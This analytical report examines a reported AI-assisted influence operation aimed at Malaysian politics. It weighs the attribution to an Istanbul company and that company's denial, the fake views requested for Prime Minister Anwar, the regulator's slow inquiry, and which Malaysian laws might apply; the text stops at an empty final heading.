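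In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a real election. About 2,300 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points.

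Those effects are large compared with those of political advertising, but they don't transfer to the Malaysian case. The participants had agreed to take part in a study and spent several minutes in a conversation about the candidates. Anthropic describes the Malaysian platform as using accounts to repost material and inflate numbers. It doesn't mention a chatbot, and a voter scrolling past a repost gets no argument tailored to their objections. The experiments are better evidence of what a future operator might build.

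Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom, across 707 political issues. Tailoring the argument to what the model knew about the person added less than one percentage point to its effect on average. Training a model specifically to persuade, or instructing it to use plenty of facts and evidence, made much more difference. The voter-targeting system's constituency profiles are cruder than information about an individual, so they would probably add even less to a message's persuasive power. However, the study didn't test using profiles to choose which seats to fight or which disputes to inflame, and they may be more useful for that.

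The best evidence on fake accounts is older and comes from a real campaign. Eady, Paskhalis, Zilinsky and colleagues (2023, *Nature Communications*) studied the Russian accounts that posted on Twitter before the 2016 US election. They linked survey answers from nearly 1,500 Americans to what had appeared in each person's Twitter feed. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to the accounts. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. A study of that size could have missed a very small effect, and it couldn't measure any influence through news coverage of the accounts. It still gives some reason to doubt that a thousand accounts on X would change many votes in Malaysia.

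The closest match to Malaysia Pulse is DCWeekly, a site with links to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Generative propaganda*. DCWeekly had been copying articles from other publications, and in September 2023 it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them. Its output more than doubled, and it covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers showed articles from before and after the change to 880 American adults, who found the AI-assisted ones about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones.

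So rewriting with AI can give a fake news site more articles without making them less convincing. But researchers gave the articles to the people in the experiment, while Malaysia Pulse had to find its own readers. There is no public estimate of how many it found.

DCWeekly also shows that a site with few regular readers can still have influence. In 2023 it carried a false story that Ukraine's president had bought two luxury yachts with American aid money. That December, BBC journalists reported that the story had spread widely and that members of the US Congress had repeated it while debating aid to Ukraine. The rewritten news published alongside the story had helped the site pass for a newspaper. On Nimmo's scale, amplification by politicians would put an operation in Category Five. To gain similar influence, Malaysia Pulse would have needed a Malaysian politician or a large newspaper to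 pick up one of its stories, and Anthropic reports no case of either.

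## The company named, its denial and the unknown client

Anthropic has named a company as the platform's seller, but not the people who used the Claude account or anyone who paid for the work. An employee can use a company's account without the managers knowing, and a politician can benefit from fake views that somebody else ordered. The public evidence is weakest on the client and strongest on the seller, although a Turkish company has denied involvement.

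### Who used the Claude account

Anthropic calls the account's users "the actor" or "the people behind this operation". It doesn't say how many there were, where they were or whether they worked for the company it names. It gives more detail in some other cases, saying that it banned accounts held by employees of a business that ran fake dating apps, and that it banned the organisation behind the French news network along with its account. In the Malaysian case it mentions removing one account. The lack of detail may only reflect a shorter write-up, but the user could have been a freelance programmer or a customer with a login.

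An account's owner isn't always its user, either. Anthropic describes an unrelated case in which criminals used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Nothing in its description of the Malaysian case suggests theft.

The users were probably close to whoever was selling the platform. Anthropic takes the sales slogan from "the threat actor's own documentation" and says the same actor pursued a contract with the Malaysian regulator. A customer who had only rented the system would have had little reason to put a sales slogan in its documentation or pursue that contract.

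### The link to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri

Anthropic says its investigation found "clear links" to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul-based technology company. It also makes the stronger claim that the company sold access to the platform as a service. A company could have clear links to a platform because it rented out the servers or once employed the programmer, without selling access to it.

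Anthropic doesn't explain what the "clear links" are or give a level of confidence. Elsewhere in the September report, it attaches "high confidence" to findings about Russian state media and Chinese AI developers. Investigators have no agreed meaning for "clear links", though the phrase sounds firm.

The possible links differ a lot in strength. The company's name in a sales document would be weak evidence, because anyone could have put it there. An account opened with the company's email address and paid for with its card would be much stronger evidence. Anthropic can see such details for its own customers, so its finding deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But Anthropic says that people running influence operations hid their access to Claude with foreign phone numbers, rotated accounts and services that mask a user's location. It doesn't say whether the operators of the Malaysian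 platform did so.

Nobody outside Anthropic has publicly confirmed the link. The first news reports repeated it, sometimes with small changes. For example, Kalaycı (2026), in *Yapay Zeka Şirketi, Malezya Seçimlerini Manipüle Ettiği İddiasında Bulundu*, wrote that the company publicly presented itself as a provider of defensive cyber intelligence, but Anthropic says this about the platform, not the company.

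Samanyolu Haber's *Türkiye bağlantılı şirketten Malezya seçimlerinde akıl almaz oyunlar* (2026) reports that BBS says it provides cybersecurity to public institutions, banks, energy companies, airlines and telecommunications firms, and that it doesn't name its public-sector customers. Many honest security companies fit this description and often keep their customers' names confidential, though a security company would also be a natural seller for a product disguised as a cyber intelligence tool. Samanyolu Haber also notes that Anthropic reports no use of the system for anyone in Turkey.

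### The denial

Within a day, on the afternoon of 11 September, 12punto's *Anthropic’ten Türkiye bağlantılı seçim manipülasyonu iddiası* (2026) reported that BBS Teknoloji rejected the claims. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic’ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması* reported that the Turkish company concerned had rejected the accusation and pointed to a similarity of names.

The Turkish outlets treat BBS Teknoloji as the company that Anthropic accused, but Anthropic doesn't use that name. If BBS Teknoloji is short for BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the accused company is saying that Anthropic confused it with another firm. If they are separate companies, BBS Teknoloji may only have been telling the public that it isn't the company in Anthropic's report. In that case, its denial would not be evidence against Anthropic's finding, and the accused company would not have responded.

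Neither name is complete, because Turkish law requires a company's registered name to include its legal form, such as "limited" or "joint-stock" company. Anthropic gives no legal form, registration number or street address. The registration number alone would have shown which company it meant.

A mix-up is plausible because the name is generic. "Bilişim Teknolojileri" means "information technologies", and more than one company uses the initials BBS. IBM lists Bilgi Birikim Sistemleri, an Istanbul computer supplier also known as BBS, among its business partners. *BBS Technology Provides Tailored Cybersecurity Solutions*, a profile in the trade publication Security MEA, describes a security firm whose name in Turkish would be BBS Teknoloji. No public evidence connects either company with the platform, or shows that the firm in the profile issued the denial.

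Anthropic had not publicly answered the denial by early December, and it doesn't say whether it contacted BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri before naming it. On 2 December the case study still named the company and carried no correction. Its wording doesn't appear to have changed, since it still contained the "clear links", the sales slogan and the request for views that reporters in Turkey and Malaysia had quoted on 11 and 12 September.

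Anthropic left BBS Teknoloji's name up for nearly twelve weeks after the company's public denial. This is some evidence that Anthropic stands by naming it, since wrongly accusing a company of election manipulation could be expensive. The evidence isn't strong, because companies can be slow to correct their publications and it is unclear whether BBS Teknoloji ever complained to Anthropic directly.

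### Records that could settle the attribution

The company register is the obvious first record to check, because it could show whether the two BBS names belong to one company or two. No single record would prove every link between the person typing and the company making the sale.

| Record | Who holds it | What it could show | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company registration | Turkey's trade registry, which publishes notices in a gazette | Whether the names belong to one company, and who manages it | It says nothing about who used Claude |
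| Claude account and payment details | Anthropic | Who opened the account and who paid for it | An employee may have acted alone, or used false details |
| Domain registration | The firms that registered the web addresses | Who bought Malaysia Pulse's address | Buyers can hide behind a privacy service or give a false name |
| Server rental | The hosting companies | Who paid for the servers, and what else ran on them | Unrelated customers often share one server |
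| Code history | The service that stores the repositories | Who changed the software, and when | Programmers can attach any name to a change |
| Invoices and bank records | The seller and its bank | Who bought access | A middleman may have paid |

Only the company register is fully open to the public. Starting from the indicators Anthropic published, outsiders can examine parts of the domain and code records, but the names and payments behind those records are usually private.

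These records would be more convincing together. For example, if the card that paid for Claude also paid for Malaysia Pulse's domain, and it belonged to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the company would find it hard to explain the accusation as a confusion of similar names. If the payments led to a programmer with no connection to the company, Anthropic's attribution would be much harder to defend.

### One million views for the prime minister

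Anthropic devotes one sentence to the most politically sensitive detail in its findings. It says it came across a request to give Anwar's account a million fake views, in support of the prime minister. It doesn't say who made the request or when, or whether anyone acted on it. The request could have been a line in a customer's order, which would suggest a client, but it could also have been an instruction to Claude or a number entered in the dashboard, perhaps as a programmer's test.

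Some news reports claimed more than Anthropic did. Bianet's *Turkey-based company linked to Malaysian election influence operation using Claude* (2026) opened by describing the whole operation as supporting Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim, but Anthropic reports only one request in support of him.

Other reports went too far in the opposite direction. 12punto wrote that Anthropic had found no evidence that Anwar, his party or the government ordered the operation. Samanyolu Haber wrote that the report stressed that nobody could establish who had made the request. Neither statement appears in Anthropic's case study. Anthropic says it found no evidence that any government directed the French network, but it doesn't say this about the Malaysian platform. It may simply have left the sentence out, so the omission isn't evidence against Anwar, but Anthropic hasn't cleared him either.

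The request is weak evidence about Anwar because anyone can send fake views to a public post without the account owner's permission. The software only has to open the post. A supporter could pay for views out of enthusiasm, or a party worker could do it to make a campaign look successful, and Anwar would not have to know. An opponent could also order fake views to expose them later, though nobody is known to have tried to expose these before Anthropic did.

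The seller had its own reason to use the prime minister's account, since Malaysians recognise the name and the posts already attract a large audience, which makes it an obvious choice for demonstrating a tool that inflates views. One million is also a round number that someone might enter to test whether the control works.

Still, the request shouldn't be ignored, because most of the other details Anthropic chose to publish could also fit someone who wanted to help the government or sell to it. The operators inflated figures for a senior government official, wrote dossiers against an opposition politician and civil-society organisations, and sought business from a government regulator. These details are a reason to ask people around the government what they knew, but they don't identify anyone. Anthropic has published only a few examples, and the rest of the material might fit this explanation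 less clearly.

By early December, the prime minister's office had not publicly responded to the finding about the views. Its silence is also weak evidence, because an office that knew nothing about the request might see no advantage in discussing it.

### The attempted contract with the regulator

Anthropic says the actor "pursued a contract" with Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, and that it found no evidence that the actor succeeded. The MCMC denies any part in such dealings.

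"Pursued" could describe anything from a draft proposal to a series of meetings. Samanyolu Haber pointed out that nobody has disclosed which services the approach covered or how far any talks went. Anthropic and the MCMC could both be right if the operators used Claude to write a proposal they never sent, or if a salesperson sent an email that nobody at the commission answered.

The platform was disguised as a defence against disinformation, and a regulator that deals with harmful online content might want to buy such a tool. The sellers are unlikely to have begun by telling the MCMC about a thousand fake accounts. So even evidence of a meeting wouldn't show that the commission knew what the platform could do, or that it wanted to manipulate voters.

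There may have been a contract even though Anthropic didn't find one. Anthropic could see what passed through the Claude account, which might not have included a signed agreement. The MCMC's own records, including its correspondence, visitor logs and list of suppliers, would be better evidence. Foreign companies often approach Malaysian public bodies through a local partner, so a search limited to the name BBS could miss the approach. Finding such a partner, if there was one, might also help identify a client.

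The regulator is in an awkward position because it is asking Anthropic for information about a case in which the regulator itself is named. Someone outside the commission could check the commission's records without waiting for Anthropic's answer.

### Who might have paid

Anthropic's statement that the company "sold access" seems to imply at least one buyer, though it could mean only that access was for sale. Anthropic admits it couldn't confirm who the French network's customers were, but it makes no similar statement about Malaysia.

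The client may have been Malaysian, such as a politician's aide, a party faction or a business owner hoping for favours. The dossiers are the best evidence for this. An Istanbul company had little reason to attack a particular Malaysian politician and local civil-society groups, and someone with a grudge could have supplied both the names and the allegations. A local client could also explain the voter records, since Malaysian parties have access to the electoral roll. But Anthropic has published no evidence of a payment or order from such a person. A local client who wanted to win votes might also have asked for a larger operation than one with a thousand accounts on X and a news site with no proven readership.

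The client could also have been foreign. The Russian and Chinese articles on Malaysia Pulse are the only public hint of this, and a weak one. A foreign government would have less obvious reason to want one million views for Anwar, unless it preferred him to the opposition.

The operators may also have built the Malaysian system as a sales demonstration for a customer they hoped to win. That would explain the military language, the profiles of all 222 constituencies and the choice of the prime minister's account, and it would fit the network's apparent age. Kalaycı reported that many of the fake accounts dated from 17 May 2026, a week after the operators registered Malaysia Pulse's domain. The text of Anthropic's case study doesn't give that date, though it could come from the list of indicators. If the date is right and those accounts are typical, most of the network was at most about 15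 weeks old when Anthropic closed the Claude account, and the operators would have spent some of that time making the accounts look ordinary.

The attempted MCMC contract shows that the operators were looking for customers, which supports the idea of a demonstration. It doesn't show that the demonstration was meant for the MCMC. A regulator might well have objected to fake views on the prime minister's account, so a political customer seems a more likely audience.

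A demonstration doesn't explain all the evidence, though. A salesperson could have used an invented politician to show how the dossiers worked, and using millions of real voter records was a serious risk to take for a presentation. The dashboard's figures "in the millions" would also be odd if nobody had used the system, unless the operators had generated them in tests or made them up to impress buyers.

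The operators might instead have built the platform without a particular buyer in mind, planning to offer it to several parties before the next general election. AI makes this cheaper, because a small team can have Claude write software that would once have required a larger staff. Anthropic says the platform "primarily" targeted Malaysia, so the operators may also have meant to sell it elsewhere. But Malaysia is a slightly odd first market for a company in Istanbul, unless someone at the company had contacts in Malaysia. Attacks on one opposition politician would also be hard to sell to that politician's allies.

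These explanations can overlap. The operators could have built the system without a client, used it for a demonstration and then found one, or a single client could have paid for a system that the operators later tried to sell to others. Of the details Anthropic has made public, the dossiers point most clearly to a client, while the network's age and small reach better fit a demonstration or an unfinished product.

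Dates would help separate these possibilities. If money arrived before the operators began drafting the dossiers, somebody probably ordered them. If the drafts came months before any payment, they look more like samples. Anthropic should be able to date the drafts from its records, but the seller or its bank is more likely to have evidence of a payment.

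## From the regulator's first statement to the questions in Parliament

The Malaysian authorities reacted quickly at first. CNA reported Anthropic's findings shortly after 1 pm Malaysian time on 11 September, and the MCMC issued a statement by about 9 pm. Little has visibly happened since. The government gave at least three accounts of its response in November, and each centred on a request to Anthropic for information.

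### The statement of 11 September

The commission took the report seriously and was examining the issues it raised, according to The Star's *MCMC takes Anthropic report seriously, reviewing issues raised* (2026). Haizan quotes more of the statement, in which the MCMC promised to seek information and clarification from "relevant parties" to establish the facts and their context. It would then use the evidence it obtained to decide on suitable follow-up within its powers, which might include working with other authorities.

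Utusan Malaysia's *MCMC nafi manipulasi sentimen politik* (2026) reported that the commission, in the same statement, denied any role in influencing political sentiment, but Anthropic had not accused it of that. Anthropic mentioned the commission only as a body the operators hoped to sell to, so the commission needed to say whether it had ever heard from them. Its claim to have had no part in any "activity or dealings" of the kind described could mean that nobody had approached it, or only that it had bought nothing. In the passages Haizan quotes, the commission doesn't say whether anyone on its staff received a proposal or attended a meeting.

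The MCMC also issued its denial within about eight hours of CNA's report. That is enough time to ask senior officials whether they know of a contract, but probably not to search years of correspondence and supplier records. The MCMC had not publicly reported any such search by 5 December.

### Calls for a wider investigation

The first detailed demands came from the Malaysian Chinese Association (MCA), a party in the government that belongs to Barisan Nasional. Neow Choo Seong is information chief of the MCA's youth wing and Barisan's communications director. In a statement dated 11 September, which appeared in The Straits Times the next day, he called for the MCMC, the police and CyberSecurity Malaysia, a government agency, to investigate together, identify the network's "domestic or foreign backers" and hold them accountable under the law.

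Neow also called for laws against using generative AI for deepfakes, coordinated disinformation and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). He said communications minister Fahmi and the MCMC should explain how prepared the country was, and asked how anyone could be sure that no similar operation was still running undetected.

He asked why a private company had found the operation first. Anthropic did so because it could look inside the Claude account, while the MCMC could see only what the operators had put online. It is harder to explain what the MCMC has done since 10 September, when it had the account names and web addresses in Anthropic's indicators to start from.

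On 16 September, *Siasat segera siapa biayai operasi politik AI* (Abd. Halim, 2026) reported a call for the government to find out who had financed and directed the operation. The call was about alleged foreign interference, while Neow's more careful wording allowed for the possibility of a Malaysian client.

In Parliament on 21 October, Amirudin Shari, a vice-president of Anwar's party, faced a call for the prime minister to address allegations of fake social media support. According to *Amirudin dodges call for Anwar to address fake social media support allegations* (Sheik Mazrul, 2026), he avoided the call, warned about the threat from AI and asked for guidelines. Such allegations predate Anthropic's findings, so the exchange may not have been only about the platform. It still shows that fake support was causing the government political trouble six weeks after Anthropic published.

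### The answers in November

On 4 November, Fahmi said the commission was seeking further information and clarification from Anthropic, The Star reported. This was nearly eight weeks after the MCMC promised to approach "relevant parties". The phrase could have covered X, the Istanbul company and the firms that hosted the fake news site, but the November statements reported in the press mention only Anthropic.

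The government gave Parliament another answer on 11 November. Little else is known about it, but Wan Saiful, the opposition member who raised the case later that month, said the government was still giving the same answer on 23 November. If he was right, the government had already told members on 11 November that the commission was waiting for Anthropic.

The fullest account came on 17 November, in the Communications Ministry's written reply to Ronald Kiandee, another opposition member. Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026), a Danish version of a report by the news agency AFP, quotes several passages from the reply. The ministry summarised Anthropic's findings about the targeting system, the fake accounts and the fake news operation. It said the MCMC was obtaining more information and a fuller explanation of the report from Anthropic, and would then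 consider appropriate follow-up. It also promised to monitor AI misuse more closely and cooperate more with technology companies, and mentioned an AI bill the government is drafting.

In the passage AFP quotes, the ministry said Anthropic had claimed that a "foreign actor" used Claude. Anthropic links the platform to an Istanbul company but doesn't say where the people using the account were. An inquiry that starts by assuming a foreign culprit could miss a Malaysian who supplied the voter records or ordered the dossiers. The ministry may have meant the phrase only as shorthand, though. According to *Malasia pide explicaciones a Anthropic por el presunto uso de su IA* (Vila Camino, 2026), the commission wants to find out who was behind the operation and who may be responsible, which could include people in Malaysia.

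News agencies carried the reply abroad on 18 November, and some of the coverage overstated the Malaysian response. EconoTimes' *Malaysia Seeks Anthropic Details Before Regulator Decides on Legal Action* (2026) reported that the regulator would decide whether legal action was needed. AFP's version used the phrase "appropriate follow-up", which commits the MCMC to much less and could mean a criminal investigation, a letter to X or a decision to close the file. Vila Camino refers to a parliamentary investigation, but the other reports describe only questions from members and an inquiry by the regulator. No parliamentary committee is known to have taken up the case.

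### The exchange on 23 November

Wan Saiful asked Teo, the deputy minister, how much longer the investigation would take. She told the House that the commission had heard nothing from Anthropic and so had no new information. Wan Saiful objected that this was the same as the answer given on 11 November. "I can only provide an answer if there are new developments," Teo said, according to Morden.

The unchanged answer suggests that the commission had not found another line of inquiry in those twelve days, or at least none that Teo was prepared to mention. If nothing had changed, an honest minister would have had to say much the same thing again.

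Teo then told members that anyone with evidence of AI manipulation involving Anwar's social media accounts should bring it to Parliament or the MCMC (The Star, *Report AI political manipulation, Teo tells MPs*, 2026). She said that investigations need details and that "we cannot simply pluck evidence from the air".

Wan Saiful had clashed with Teo over the regulator before. Malaysiakini's *Bersatu MP skewers MCMC inaction over PM's foreigners subsidy claim* describes him attacking the commission for not acting on allegedly inaccurate remarks by Anwar. His November complaint was therefore part of a longer argument that the MCMC goes easy on the prime minister. The earlier case may be a poor example, because if Anwar made those remarks in the House, the constitution largely protected them from legal action and the commission could have done little about them.

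### What the commission asked for

Neither the MCMC nor the ministry has published the request. The government has described it only as a request for information and clarification about Anthropic's report. Nobody has said publicly when the commission sent it, which office it went to, what questions it contained or whether it included a deadline.

The date of the commission's request determines how long Anthropic has been silent. If the commission wrote on 11 September, the day it promised to seek clarification, 73 days had passed without an answer when Teo spoke on 23 November. If it wrote on 4 November, the day of Fahmi's statement, only 19 days had passed. A ten-week silence would be hard to excuse, but 19 days would be normal for a foreign regulator's questions about a customer, especially if lawyers had to approve the reply.

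Some questions would be much easier for Anthropic to answer than others. It could explain, without naming a customer, what it meant by saying the operators "pursued a contract" with the regulator. Names, payment details and full conversations are more sensitive, and a company might refuse to release them without a formal legal order. If the commission put all of this into one letter, the difficult questions may be delaying answers to the easy ones.

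The government could give the date of the request and say in general terms what it covers, such as whether the commission asked for the account holder's identity, without harming an investigation. Members of Parliament could then judge whether the commission had asked for the right things and whether any delay was Anthropic's fault.

### No reported reply

As of 5 December 2026, no news outlet had reported a reply from Anthropic, and the company is not known to have commented publicly on the request. No further developments had been reported since Teo's statement on 23 November.

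Teo spoke of a lack of feedback, and nobody in the government is reported to have said that Anthropic turned the request down. Only the government's side of the correspondence is public. Anthropic has not confirmed that it received the request, and its account may differ.

A request like this can go unanswered for several ordinary reasons. It may have gone to a general address and never reached the team that investigates misuse. Anthropic may have acknowledged it and asked for a formal legal order, which an official could still describe as no useful response. The company may be working on a reply, or may have sent one after 23 November that the government hasn't announced. It may also have decided to ignore the request, but the public evidence doesn't make that more likely than the other explanations.

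Anthropic also has a reason to be careful that is specific to this case. It says the operators tried to win the MCMC, the regulator asking for the information, as a customer. The MCMC also belongs to a government whose prime minister was to receive a million fake views. If Anthropic handed over everything it had, it might be giving evidence to an organisation with an interest in what it showed. Nothing suggests that the MCMC would misuse it, and Anthropic hasn't cited this concern, but a cautious company might prefer to deal with the police or send the information through American authorities.

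Still, Anthropic's silence is hard to reconcile with its stated aim of giving governments a clearer view of new threats. Its findings named an Istanbul company and Malaysia's prime minister. After making such serious allegations in public, it should at least tell Malaysia whether it will answer questions about them. It could briefly say that it has received the request and is considering it without disclosing anything about its customer.

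### Does the commission have to wait?

The government's argument for waiting has some merit. Anthropic, X and the seller's bank probably hold the best evidence of who ran and paid for the platform, and the MCMC can't simply inspect it. An investigation could also do harm if it named Malaysian politicians on the basis of one company's short case study, particularly with a general election likely next year. Since Anthropic found no sign that the operation had reached genuine communities, the MCMC may reasonably think other cases are more urgent.

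It doesn't follow that the commission can do nothing. Teo's remark about plucking evidence from the air would be fair if Anthropic had published only a general warning, but it also published indicators that outsiders can follow up. The commission could start with the following steps, none of which needs Anthropic's help:

- save whatever remains of the fake accounts, the YouTube channel and Malaysia Pulse before it disappears
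- compare the site's articles with the Malaysian newspapers it copied, and ask their editors whether anyone offered them a dossier
- ask Malaysian technology suppliers and political consultants whether anyone offered them the platform
- search its own records for any contact with the seller

None of these is certain to identify a client, but a negative result would also be useful. For example, if a thorough search of the commission's own records found nothing, that could provide evidence to support a quick denial.

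The commission may already have done some of this, but no such work had become public by 5 December. Investigators often have good reason to keep their work confidential, and a minister might not want to describe it in a budget debate. Still, Teo could have told the House that the commission was pursuing other leads without naming them. The reports of her speech mention only the wait for Anthropic and the appeal to members.

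Two other cases from 2026 show how the MCMC acts when it has more information. In early February, a fake article claimed that Teresa Kok, a government MP, had proposed halal certification for food made with pork. The Star's *MCMC opens eight probe papers over fake article implicating Seputeh MP* (2026) reported that the commission had opened eight investigation papers, or formal case files, and had, according to Fahmi, identified all the suspects.

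That was probably an easier case. The commission had a specific false claim and could look for the people who spread it, who may well have been Malaysians posting from their own accounts. The platform's operators used invented people and changed their internet addresses. But the commission doesn't need a suspect's name to open a case file, and it is not known to have opened one over the platform. Two such different cases can't show that the commission is biased, even though Kok belongs to the governing coalition and the dossiers attacked an opposition politician. The Kok case does show that the commission can act quickly on false political content.

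The other case involved two foreign technology companies, X and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Bernama's *MCMC TO TAKE LEGAL ACTION AGAINST X* (2026) reported on 13 January that the commission had appointed solicitors to sue them. The commission said people had used Grok to create and spread harmful content, including sexually explicit images manipulated without consent. It accused both companies of failing to keep Malaysian users safe.

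Anthropic is in a different position because it found the abuse itself, closed the account and told the public, and no Malaysian official is known to have accused it of breaking the law. A lawsuit would make little sense while the commission wants the company's help. The Grok dispute may matter more for the commission's dealings with X. X's records could show who ran the fake accounts, but the company may be slow to help a regulator that has threatened to sue it.

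### Who should investigate the regulator's part

An unsuccessful sales approach makes the MCMC a possible witness rather than a suspect, since its staff may have met the seller or seen its brochure. But investigators don't normally let a witness decide which of its own records are relevant.

This criticism therefore applies strongly to checking whether the MCMC had contact with the seller, and only weakly to the rest of the case. The MCMC has technical staff and experience with online content, so it makes sense for it to trace the domains and deal with the social media companies. But it shouldn't be the only body to check its own contact with the seller, because even if it did that work perfectly and found nothing, people who already distrust it would have little reason to believe the result.

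Neow's proposed joint investigation would help with this, because police officers could examine the commission's files. But an inquiry into the fake views for the prime minister needs someone who doesn't answer to his ministers, and both the commission and the police do. The commission comes under Fahmi, who belongs to Anwar's party, and the police come under another minister in Anwar's cabinet. Meta also linked the police to the network of fake accounts it removed in 2022.

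A parliamentary committee with opposition members could ask the MCMC for its correspondence with security suppliers and question the officials who deal with them, while the MCMC continued the technical work. The committee's members might have conflicts of interest, because their parties could have been the platform's customers or targets. But government and opposition members could watch each other, which would make it harder for either side to hide an inconvenient document. No minister is reported to have proposed or rejected such a committee.

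Members of Parliament may also be more useful as witnesses than Wan Saiful's exchange with Teo suggests. They can't see Anthropic's records or X's logs, but a firm selling election manipulation needs political customers, and Malaysian politicians and their staff are the obvious people to approach. Some may have heard a sales pitch or received a dossier, so Teo's request for evidence was reasonable in that respect. However, a politician who had been offered the platform might hesitate to report it to a regulator that was also on the seller's list of prospective customers.

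## What Malaysia can compel and the law it is drafting

The MCMC can order people to give it information, and anyone in Malaysia who ignores such an order risks prison. The government has not explained why the commission sent Anthropic a request instead. The most likely reason is that the commission's power over a company in San Francisco is uncertain, and an order it can't enforce might get a slower answer than a request.

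### The power to order an answer

Section 73 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, the commission's main statute, lets the commission order anyone to hand over information or documents it believes are relevant to its work. The Parliament of Malaysia's *Communications and Multimedia (Amendment) Bill 2024* set the maximum penalty for disobeying at 1 million ringgit, ten years in prison or both. A court can add 100,000 ringgit for each day the refusal continues after conviction. Someone who answers but leaves out relevant information, or knowingly gives false information, faces a fine of up to 500,000 ringgit and up to six months in prison. Most of the amendments took effect on 11 February 2025, according to AMCHAM Malaysia's *Amendments to the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 Come into Force*.

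It is less clear whether this power covers Anthropic. Under section 4 of the *Communications and Multimedia Act 1998*, the law applies to people outside Malaysia if they hold a Malaysian licence or provide "relevant facilities or services" in the country. Parliament wrote this with telephone and broadcasting companies in mind, but the definitions are broad. A "content applications service" delivers content over a network, and content includes text. Claude, which Anthropic sells in Malaysia, fits that definition fairly well. The commission seems to think the Act covers AI companies, since it decided in January 2026 to sue xAI over its chatbot, Grok.

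Anthropic could reply that the account behind the platform may have belonged to a customer in Turkey, in which case it provided the service there, not in Malaysia. A Malaysian court might accept or reject that argument. Even if the commission won, American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties, so a fine would matter only if Anthropic had staff or money in Malaysia. The commission could also block Claude, as it blocked Grok for part of January 2026. A block would punish Malaysian users who had done nothing wrong and would probably end any chance of voluntary help.

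A request was therefore a sensible first step. But if Anthropic does not reply, a formal instruction would have little downside for the commission. It would put the questions and a deadline on record and give Anthropic's lawyers something definite to accept or refuse.

The power is much stronger inside Malaysia, where the commission could use it on a political consultant who had heard the sales pitch or a local company that rented the operators a server. A new section 73A also lets its officers enter the premises of anyone who provides services related to a communications system and inspect their information.

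Two further powers would suit this case well, but may not be available yet. Section 252A would let police or commission officers require someone to preserve communications data that might otherwise disappear, and section 252B would let them demand the data by written notice (Toh, Boo and Yee, 2025, *TMT 2025*). Communications data means details such as a message's origin, time and route, and the subscriber's identity. The minister left both sections out when the other amendments took effect. They were not yet in force when the commission consulted companies on how they should work, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Public Consultation Paper Issued on Proposed Regulatory Framework*. It is unclear whether the minister has brought them into force since.

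### Offences that might fit

A power to demand evidence is most useful when investigators know which offence they are investigating. Four Malaysian laws might cover parts of what Anthropic describes, and the table gives the most relevant offence or duty in each.

| Law | What it might cover | Maximum penalty | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications and Multimedia Act, section 233 | Sending false content to harass or defraud someone | RM500,000 and two years, plus RM5,000 a day after conviction | Foreign licensees and companies that provide services in Malaysia |
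| Online Safety Act 2025 | A licensed service's failure to manage harmful content | RM10 million | Licensed services, including foreign ones |
| Election Offences Act 1954, section 4A | Stirring up racial or class hostility to influence votes | RM10,000 and five years | None stated |
| Personal Data Protection Act 2010, section 130 | Taking or selling personal data without permission from the organisation that holds it | RM500,000 and three years | Mainly companies established in Malaysia or using equipment there |

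Section 233 is the natural charge for the dossiers. Conventus Law, a legal news site, reports that the 2025 amendments raised the maximum fine tenfold and doubled the prison term. A second article on the site says that new explanatory notes list false material among the prohibited kinds of content. Besides showing that the material is false, a prosecutor must prove a purpose such as harassing, threatening or defrauding someone. A dossier that invents crimes by a politician could meet that requirement if the operators sent it to anybody. Rewritten news stories under invented bylines probably couldn't, since most of their content may be true.

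It is also doubtful that the section covers a seller in Istanbul. A company that runs a news site for Malaysian readers arguably provides a service in Malaysia, but a person who opens fake accounts on X is using someone else's service and would fall outside a narrow reading of section 4. Anthropic is an even less likely defendant, because nothing suggests that it knowingly sent false content to anyone.

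The Online Safety Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires services licensed under the communications act to reduce users' exposure to harmful content, let people report it and publish a safety plan. Its list of harmful content includes material that may promote hostility among the public but has no general category for political falsehoods or fake accounts. The law applies to X and YouTube, not to Anthropic or the Istanbul company.

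Even X may fall outside Malaysia's licensing requirement, which applies to social media services with at least eight million users in the country. X told the commission in early 2025 that it had fewer. The amended communications act lets the minister treat services as registered even if they haven't applied, so a company can't avoid its duties by not applying, but the amendment doesn't settle how many Malaysians use X.

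The Election Offences Act comes closest to the platform's alleged purpose. Its ban on promoting racial hostility covers acts "before, during or after" an election, so it could apply even though the general election is probably months away. The ban could also apply to a Malaysian client who acted through someone else. Anthropic says the platform targeted race, religion and royalty, but the company has not published any post that stirred up hostility. The act also bans false statements about a candidate's personal character, but a politician attacked in mid-2026 was not yet a candidate in the next general election. Its campaign spending limits, RM200,000 for each parliamentary candidate, apply only once the Election Commission has given notice of an election.

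The data protection law could cover the voter records. It treats political opinions and religious beliefs as sensitive, but not ethnicity. It exempts the federal and state governments, so the Election Commission would not be liable under it for a leak. It also applies only to commercial transactions, so it may not cover a party's ordinary campaigning, though selling voter profiles to a client would probably count as commercial. The offence in section 130 depends on how the operators got the data, and nobody has established that. If a party lawfully held a copy of the roll and gave it to them, the charge might fail.

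None of the four laws makes it an offence simply to run a thousand fake accounts or inflate a post's views. Some of the conduct Anthropic described may therefore have broken X's and Anthropic's rules without breaking Malaysian law. Neow's proposal to outlaw astroturfing would fill that gap, but the law would have to define astroturfing carefully to avoid covering volunteers who share a party's posts.

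### What Anthropic may disclose

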